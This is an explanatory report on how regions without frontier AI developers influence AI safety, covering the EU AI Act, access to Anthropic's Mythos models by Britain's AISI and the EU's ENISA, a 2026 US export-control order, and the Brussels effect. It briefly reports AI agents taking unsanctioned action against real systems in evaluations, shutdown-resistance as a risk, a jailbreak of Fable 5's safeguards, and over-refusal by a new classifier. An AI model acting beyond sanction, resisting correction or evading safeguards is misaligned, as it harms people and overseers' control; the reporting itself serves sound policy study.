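# Frontier AI capability and regional influence over AI safety and governance

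## Where frontier AI is built and what influence over its safety means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, but people and firms almost everywhere use them. Governments elsewhere, including those in the European Union, therefore have to govern models built by foreign companies that answer first to another state. Some analysts think this leaves these governments with little influence over AI safety. Others think a large market and competent outside testing can give a region as much influence as having its own laboratory would.

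Safety in this debate mostly means preventing severe harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main dangers as help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A model acquires such capabilities in training, and every product that runs on it inherits them. An authority that inspects one product, such as a tutoring app, may see no sign of them, so it matters where the model is trained and who can influence the company that trains it.

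### General-purpose models and frontier models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made "general-purpose AI" (GPAI) a legal term. It defines a GPAI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The Act imposes heavier duties for GPAI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though a developer may argue that its model is an exception.

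A general model can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one that also does them well compared with its contemporaries. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 defined a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which others build) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model between the two thresholds is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model under California law.

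Both numbers measure the size of the effort, which is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It credits careful selection of the training data. Legislators still use the number of operations because outsiders can estimate it and it is available before anyone has tested the model.

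### Who builds them

Countries' frontier AI output is usually compared by counting "notable" models. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports eight from South Korea, citing the country's science ministry.

These figures need some care because staff at Epoch AI, a research group, pick the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. The list is not exhaustive, and a notable model need not be a frontier model. The counts can also change. In the chapter's first edition, in April 2026, Stanford HAI listed 50 American models, 30 Chinese, five South Korean and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. South Korea's ministry then asked for further checks, and Stanford agreed to raise the Korean figure to eight, according to The Asia Business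 Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop domestic models. A count that changes this much after a ministry's request is weak evidence of which country ranks third or fourth, but the gap between the top two and everyone else is much too large for such corrections to matter.

Saying where frontier AI is built really means naming a small number of firms. Of the 95 notable models in the April edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. American and Chinese models are closer in quality than in number. The same report records that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

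South Korea shows that a country can have a lively AI industry, even the third-best in the world, without having a frontier developer. Kim (2026) reported that in August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed the country a clear third behind the United States and China, with the start-ups Motif Technologies and Upstage making the best models outside those two countries. Brookings still judges Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese systems.

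### States without a frontier developer

An "AI middle power" is a state or bloc that has no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or rules that affect how people use frontier models. Earlier writers applied the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define it by a state's position in the AI economy, so they include Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are all drafting demanding AI laws.

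Under their criterion, a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to published third-party estimates. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated compute (the amount of calculation used in training).

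Training compute has to be estimated because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their largest models or of the training data. Epoch AI calculates a training run's compute from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or from the model's design and the volume of its data. Where neither is possible, Epoch infers a figure from benchmark scores. A single larger training run by Mistral could also move France across the threshold, without any change in French law or in France's international influence. The criterion is still sensible because it tracks a real legal difference. A state that hosts the developer can regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities. Any other state must deal with "companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

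Britain is harder to place. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014 (Fortune, 2025). Britain might count as a host on a literal reading of the headquarters rule, but DeepMind's ownership suggests otherwise. So does the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed that December with Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The agreement promises Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, "priority technical access" to the company's models. It runs for 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force.

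Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their middle powers, which seems the better classification. British law applies to the people and offices in London, while Kenya and Brazil have no such legal reach over any frontier laboratory. But the parent company in California presumably makes the final decision to train or release a Gemini model.

### Three kinds of safety norm

A safety norm is a rule or settled practice on how developers test, secure, release or withhold their models. Some norms are law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and to carry out adversarial testing, in which they attack their own models to find failures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Among the middle powers, only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are binding.

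Other norms come from what companies do, without a vote in any parliament. Developers decide whether to publish a model's parameters, keep the model on their own servers or hold it back entirely, and so they decide what the rest of the world can know about it. In 2025 they offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without possessing it, and they released 80 of the 95 without the training code. Stanford HAI warns that this secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check safety claims.

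Influence over safety can also mean shaping how models are evaluated, including what testers look for, how early they see a model and how deeply they may examine it. AISI is the best-known public tester, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models before release. Nearly all of this work depends on the developers' consent. AISI has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot compel changes to them. Private evaluators describe their access as inconsistent and say they get days for work that they would like weeks to do. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a second agreement with the company, on joint research, after two years of collaboration that included frontier-model testing. The relationship appears close, though either side could end it.

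The categories overlap in places. The EU's Code of Practice for GPAI is a voluntary company practice, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. The distinction is still useful because a region can be strong in one kind of norm and weak in another. Britain, for example, has no statute that places duties on developers of GPAI models, but its testers are among the few outsiders who can examine frontier models before release.

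### A test for influence

Governments and commentators often treat a new law, a summit or a signature as proof of influence. A stricter test looks at conduct: **a region has influence over AI safety when a developer does something about safety that it would not have done without that region.**

On this test, a law that requires companies to do what they already do has no influence unless one of them wants to stop. Signing a code counts only if the company then behaves differently. Influence can also exist without binding law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the guidance creates no enforceable duty. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. These were presumably mostly firms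 that use models rather than develop them, and a frontier developer abroad would be harder to influence, but the example meets the test because companies changed their conduct after a public body asked them to.

Influence over safety also varies in degree. A developer that writes extra documents for European customers but sells them the same model as everyone else has changed less than one that alters its model worldwide. Influence can also make safety worse, as it would if a new competitor from a region led an established developer to shorten its tests.

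The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe how the same company would behave in a world without the EU. Companies also face several pressures at once. A developer that publishes a safety framework may be complying with Californian law, preparing for European law, reassuring its customers or following a policy its own staff wrote years earlier. Even the developer may not know which reason was decisive. Much of the relevant conduct also happens inside companies that disclose less each year.

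Research has so far concentrated on the text of the rules, which is easier to study than how they are applied. Schwab and colleagues coded what each legal instrument requires and of whom, but they did not observe whether companies file the reports or whether authorities act on them. They put the gap between law and practice first among the questions for future research, and say that studying it will take fieldwork.

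Some evidence comes closer to comparing what developers do with and without outside influence. A safety measure may appear only in the region that demanded it, take effect on the date set by law, or be dropped once the demand ends. A developer may also fix a flaw before release after a tester reports it. These cases are stronger evidence of influence than the number of statutes, but there are far fewer of them.

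### Two views of what a region needs

Those who believe that influence requires capability argue that an outside government cannot see how a developer trained a model, because the developer no longer publishes that information. It cannot test a model unless the developer agrees, and if it has never trained one, it may struggle to know what to test for. Above all, it has little bargaining power, because shutting a model out of its market would hurt its own hospitals, banks and manufacturers, which by then rely on it. The developer's home government, meanwhile, can interrupt supply for its own reasons. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, according to Brookings, which concludes that for Europe "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". Before the AI Act became law, Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics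 and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, already saw little evidence that the EU could lead the world in AI while it lacked major technology companies and investment.

The opposing view is that a region can restrain frontier models without building them, and may do it better that way. Frontier developers want customers in rich markets, so whoever writes the rules of such a market has influence over them. OMFIF's *Europe's AI moment*, from a think tank on central banking and economic policy, grants that Europe has no model to rival ChatGPT or Gemini but points to the EU's data-protection law, which changed how companies behaved well beyond Europe. Even Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology firms behave. A region with no leading developer of its own to protect can also judge models more strictly, and may be more credible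 when it does. People in the countries surveyed for the Stanford HAI report trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. Outside testers can also find problems that a developer missed or would rather not publicise. In July 2026 AISI reported nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. On this view, one more frontier developer would mainly add to the pressure to release early, and it would be better to have many smaller developers and models open to inspection, so that no single company or government sets the terms for everyone.

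Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose essays Schwab and colleagues discuss, accepts half of the first view. Leicht thinks that attempts by middle powers to constrain frontier development were always marginal and now do harm, but also considers the urge towards national self-sufficiency a mistake, and would have these states concentrate on how AI is used. Evidence that a region lacks influence without a frontier developer therefore does not settle whether building one would give it influence.

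A region might gain or lose influence in several ways. One is access to the models for its users and testers. Another is market rules, which may spread beyond its borders through companies' conduct or other states' laws, a process known as the Brussels effect. States can also act through alliances and through the supply chain, since Europe, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory chips that the American industry needs. A region can also try to build a frontier developer of its own, or rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The value of each option depends partly on whether a new rival leads developers to cut safety work because they expect the others to, a pattern known as a race to the bottom.

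## Access to the most capable models

A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of it, which it cannot check. The problem is worst when the developer considers the model too dangerous to sell, because then nobody can learn about it by buying it. The government still has to advise hospitals and power companies on what to protect against.

A developer may refuse access to its most capable models, or its home government may forbid access that the developer is willing to give. Both happened in 2026, mostly over Anthropic's Mythos models.

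The word "access" also covers different uses of a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who check its safety, and companies that use it to find flaws in their own systems. A bank that scans its software with Mythos has access, but it learns little about how the model's safeguards might fail. News reports often didn't separate these uses, which explains some of the confusion over who had what kind of access.

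### Britain tests Mythos while the EU waits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The company described it as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Twelve American technology companies formed the core of the programme, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other participants. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

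The AI Security Institute (AISI) also received the model, and published its results about a week after the announcement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

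A harder test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because no one was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a different simulation built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment itself.

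A developer's announcement is a poor substitute for this kind of work. Anthropic was both selling Mythos and warning about it, and either aim could lead it to stress the model's power. AISI could compare Mythos with OpenAI's models on the same tasks and state the limits of the evidence. Its record of earlier models also let it estimate how fast capabilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate.

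Authorities in the EU had no similar access. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not tested it. British banks were also closer to getting access than any EU authority. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), published on 16 April, reported that the company's head for northern Europe had promised the model to British financial institutions within days.

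The EU began pressing for access in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. At the hearing, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

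George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that month to offer access to a model with cyber skills comparable to those of Mythos, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission said it would ensure it had access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

Some doubted that the EU was missing much. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models. By June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) described the early fears about Mythos as apparently overstated. If so, waiting a few months did little harm to the EU's cyber defence. But the wait left EU officials unable to assess the fears for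 themselves, and AISI's network simulation suggests that those fears had some basis.

### What ENISA had before the June order

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency was "set to" get Mythos. The next day, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

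Accounts of what happened next conflict. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA had received access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists both among the organisations that lost the model on 12 June, but also describes ENISA as still in talks days earlier. An analysis from the London think tank Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), also describes the EU as losing access days after the offer.

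The people closest to the negotiation described only an offer of access. On 1 June the Commission referred to "possible future access". An ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing was confirmed yet, and another source said the two sides still had to agree on terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access, because the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. Even the Financial Times carried a statement from ENISA that the conditions were still under negotiation. Those conditions included how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic named no partners on 2 June and said each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting the model.

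ENISA therefore very probably had an invitation but no working access when the order came. Reports that it "received" access seem to have treated admission to the programme as use of the model. NATO's position is less clear, since its officials made no similar statement. Whether ENISA was already using Mythos affects who was responsible for the delay. If it was, Washington took a tool away from it. If it was still negotiating, the order interrupted talks that had their own difficulties and that continued for two months after Washington lifted the order.

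### The export-control order of 12 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to voluntarily submit new models to American agencies for testing 30 days before release. RUSI points out that the order put the US government ahead of any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold determined which models it covered.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, AISI, the US government and several private organisations tried to break Fable 5's safeguards.

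On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older Claude models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

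The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to reverse the order, arguing that it took a good tool away from defenders. It also includes a different account from a senior White House official, who told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours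 of "begging" the company to cooperate.

Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. But later that month OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House. Foreign governments therefore can't assume that the pressure is limited to Anthropic and that access to other developers' models is safe.

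America's allies could do very little. The Next Web reported that Downing Street asked for a British exemption and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", and other French politicians called for more support for Mistral. Some European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

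The US government and Anthropic settled the matter between themselves. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic "coordinated" with the government about their access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard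 Lutnick described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

A government got a frontier developer to change its safeguards within three weeks, which is a clear case of influence. It is doubtful that the change made anyone safer, since Anthropic says the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. AISI's influence is harder to see, because Anthropic credits the institute with helping to test Fable's safeguards but does not name any safeguard it changed as a result. Users in Europe and Asia also received the new classifier, although their governments had no part in designing it.

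### September and October: Britain loses its place and regains it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners, and did not give AISI access beforehand. According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1. British officials worried about growing protectionism among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a broader fear in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

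Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI may not have been part of a trend. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September, as the Cabinet Office stressed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that withholding one model might be an isolated decision and that the next launch would show whether it was.

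The EU's position improved in the same weeks. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), the agency had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had supplied Astra within about a week of its release, while ENISA had to wait until five months after Anthropic's first announcement to get Mythos. For a short time, neither ENISA nor AISI had access to Mythos 5.1.

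An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The stated aim was to secure US systems first. A senior official justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request probably explains Mythos 5.1 as well. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said at launch that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

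The official also called this the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra. Perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra in time for that test, or perhaps the administration tightened its practice during September. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering those models too.

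The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, and the British government confirmed it the next day. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such outcome would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

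### Why some got access and others did not

Commentators have offered several explanations for these events, most of which fit some of the cases. The main explanations for AISI and ENISA were as follows.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it; results about a week after the announcement | No access; an offer from Anthropic at the end of May |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Tested Fable's safeguards before release | Mythos 5 from September |
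| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before release | Access within about a week of release |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

**Hosting a developer** only partly explains which governments have had access to the most capable models. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters, but the models in the table belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Britain owns no part of either. France has Mistral and has had its own evaluation institute, INESIA, since early 2025, yet there is no sign that French authorities could test Mythos in April. The United States had a privileged position throughout because it has legal authority over Anthropic and OpenAI. A successful European laboratory would give European governments authority over that laboratory's models, but it would not let them inspect other companies' models, except perhaps by giving them something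 to offer in exchange.

The case for skilled evaluators rests mainly on events in the spring. AISI had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by April it had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff across all roles, but in late 2025 it still had unfilled leadership posts and was losing candidates because hiring took months. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it was not avoiding the EU altogether. The Decoder concluded that Europe lacked a body with the technical expertise to deal with the developers as an equal.

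This seems right for April, but it cannot explain what came later. AISI was no less skilled in September, yet it lost access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, but the White House put the American tests first anyway. ENISA, a fairly small agency, got access to Astra within days.

Alliance with the United States appears to have helped with admission to Glasswing. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the Financial Times, the June expansion included Australia, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and several EU members, all friendly to the United States. The list is incomplete, but it includes no African or Latin American countries.

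But friendly relations did not protect these countries on 12 June, when even Britain could not get an exemption. Nine days earlier, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) had warned that siding with a superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The October reversal is better evidence for the value of an alliance, since British ministers asked for it and got it within weeks, although it restored access that the same ally had taken away.

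**Legal powers** seem a weak explanation for access. Britain is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because AISI had the earliest access of any foreign public body and no legal power. The EU's dates in September fit better, since the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on GPAI models began on 2 August and ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both made their offers in May, before the Commission could compel anything. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement.

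Legal powers may even make access harder to get. Developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to RUSI. A flaw that a regulator finds could become the basis of a penalty. AISI cannot impose penalties, so developers risk less by giving it access, but this also makes it easier for them to refuse.

Rivalry between developers is the best explanation of what happened in May. OpenAI approached the Commission just as Anthropic was refusing to appear before Parliament, and Anthropic made its own offer less than three weeks after news of OpenAI's. MEPs and the Commission were also applying pressure, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI's offer prompted Anthropic's. Rivalry would also explain why OpenAI was so quick with Astra. But it did not make Anthropic hurry over the terms of ENISA's access, and it did not help in September, when the White House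 made the same request of both companies, because competition between two developers can help secure access only while both are free to provide it.

Skill and rivalry seem to have affected whom developers wanted to give access to, but the US government could overrule them. Britain, a middle power, built a testing body that developers found worth working with, and this won it early access to models it neither owned nor regulated. It then lost that access because US officials changed their policy, and regained it when they changed the policy again.

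### Access by consent and access by right

Critics of Britain's approach drew opposite lessons from the events of September. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, doubted that British strategy could rest on AISI for long. In his view, the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of testers could look like a foreign attempt to govern American technology. The Next Web reported both views. Mandatory testing would not address McBride's objection and might strengthen it.

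The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right to request information and evaluate GPAI models. RUSI contrasts these published rules with the classified threshold in the American executive order. Companies and the public can at least read the European rules and dispute how the AI Office applies them.

There is little evidence that ENISA's tests in September are an exercise of this right, although The Next Web calls them one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, whereas the AI Office enforces these rules. The agency got Mythos 5 through negotiation and may use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model ENISA received, and the safeguards could change the results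 considerably. No one has explained what would happen if the agency found a serious danger.

A legal right to access is most useful when a developer refuses, but even then it has gaps. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had no power over Mythos in April because Anthropic had not released it on the market. The Commission's guidelines are somewhat broader, treating a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product sold in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. That should remove one of the obstacles that delayed ENISA's access in June.

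None of this would have restored Mythos on 13 June. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the model, but an American order forbade it. If the AI Office had demanded access that day, Anthropic would have had to break American law or defy the EU. European law can make access a condition of selling in Europe, but how well this works depends on how much a developer, or its home government, would lose if the developer left that market.

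## How market rules reach developers abroad

A frontier developer that dislikes European law can stop selling in Europe, but it would give up a market of about 450 million people. In other industries, many companies have stayed and applied the EU's rules to everything they sell worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. If it works for frontier AI, a region that builds no frontier models can still make them safer around the world.

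The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies change their products outside the EU without a local law requiring it, and *de jure* when other legislatures copy the EU's rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively judged both forms likely for parts of the AI Act, then a proposal. Few countries have copied the Act so far, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, so the EU's influence on frontier developers depends mainly on the *de facto* form.

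Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both forms of the Brussels effect from the direct reach of European law. The AI Act binds a developer anywhere in the world if its models reach users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. When OpenAI tests a model because it has customers in France, it is obeying a law that already applies to it. The Brussels effect begins when OpenAI also provides the safer model to customers in Brazil.

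### Bradford's conditions

Bradford's explanation has five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies want to stay in it, and its authorities need the skill and power to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already comply. Customers must be unable to move. A bank can shift its trading to another country, but a company selling to people in Germany must follow the law that applies there. Finally, the product must be hard to split by market, so that one compliant version costs less than two versions.

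Siegmann and Anderljung treat the fourth condition slightly differently. They ask how much demand would fall if compliance made a product more expensive or worse. If European customers stopped using a model because its safeguards annoyed them, the market would shrink and the developer would have less reason to stay in it.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of the effect in digital markets. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes how Apple, Google and other companies adopted its standards worldwide, partly because flows of data over the internet are hard to separate by country. The penalties were also large enough to get the attention of company boards, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

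Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The European market is large and its customers cannot move. European law is also strict by international standards, since Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other middle-power jurisdictions they studied legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. However, their sample leaves out the United States, where California now also requires safety frameworks, which reduces what a European rule could add.

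Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The AI Office has had trouble hiring, and Iradukunda (2025), cited by Schwab and colleagues, warns that developers, rather than the Office, may end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice. But the main disagreement is over whether developers can offer different versions of their models in different markets.

### A developer's three options

A developer facing a new European rule can leave the market, make a separate version for the EU, or apply the rule everywhere. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the developer might choose.

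Suppose a model earns its developer €10 billion a year in profit outside the EU and €2 billion inside it. The EU then requires a safeguard that costs €300 million a year to develop and test. The safeguard also blocks some harmless requests. The €2 billion already allows for any European customers who dislike the safeguard, but applying it everywhere would cut the developer's profit outside the EU by 2 per cent, or €200 million. A separate European version would avoid that loss, but maintaining and testing two versions would cost an extra €400 million.

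| Option (invented figures, € million a year) | Profit outside the EU | Profit in the EU | Cost of the safeguard | Cost of a second version | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the EU | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Make a separate EU version | 10,000 | 2,000 | −300 | −400 | 11,300 |
| Apply the rule everywhere | 9,800 | 2,000 | −300 | 0 | 11,500 |

The developer applies the rule everywhere, and people outside Europe get the safeguard although their governments never asked for it.

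If the developer can instead meet the same rule with a filter that it switches on only for European users, a separate version costs €50 million rather than €400 million. That version then yields €11,650 million and becomes the best choice. The safeguard no longer spreads beyond Europe, even though the market is as large and the rule as strict as before.

The developer's EU profit and the cost of the safeguard are the same whether it releases one version of the model or a separate one for the EU, so they affect only its decision to stay in the EU market. It applies the rule abroad if a second version costs more than the €200 million it would lose in this example by doing so.

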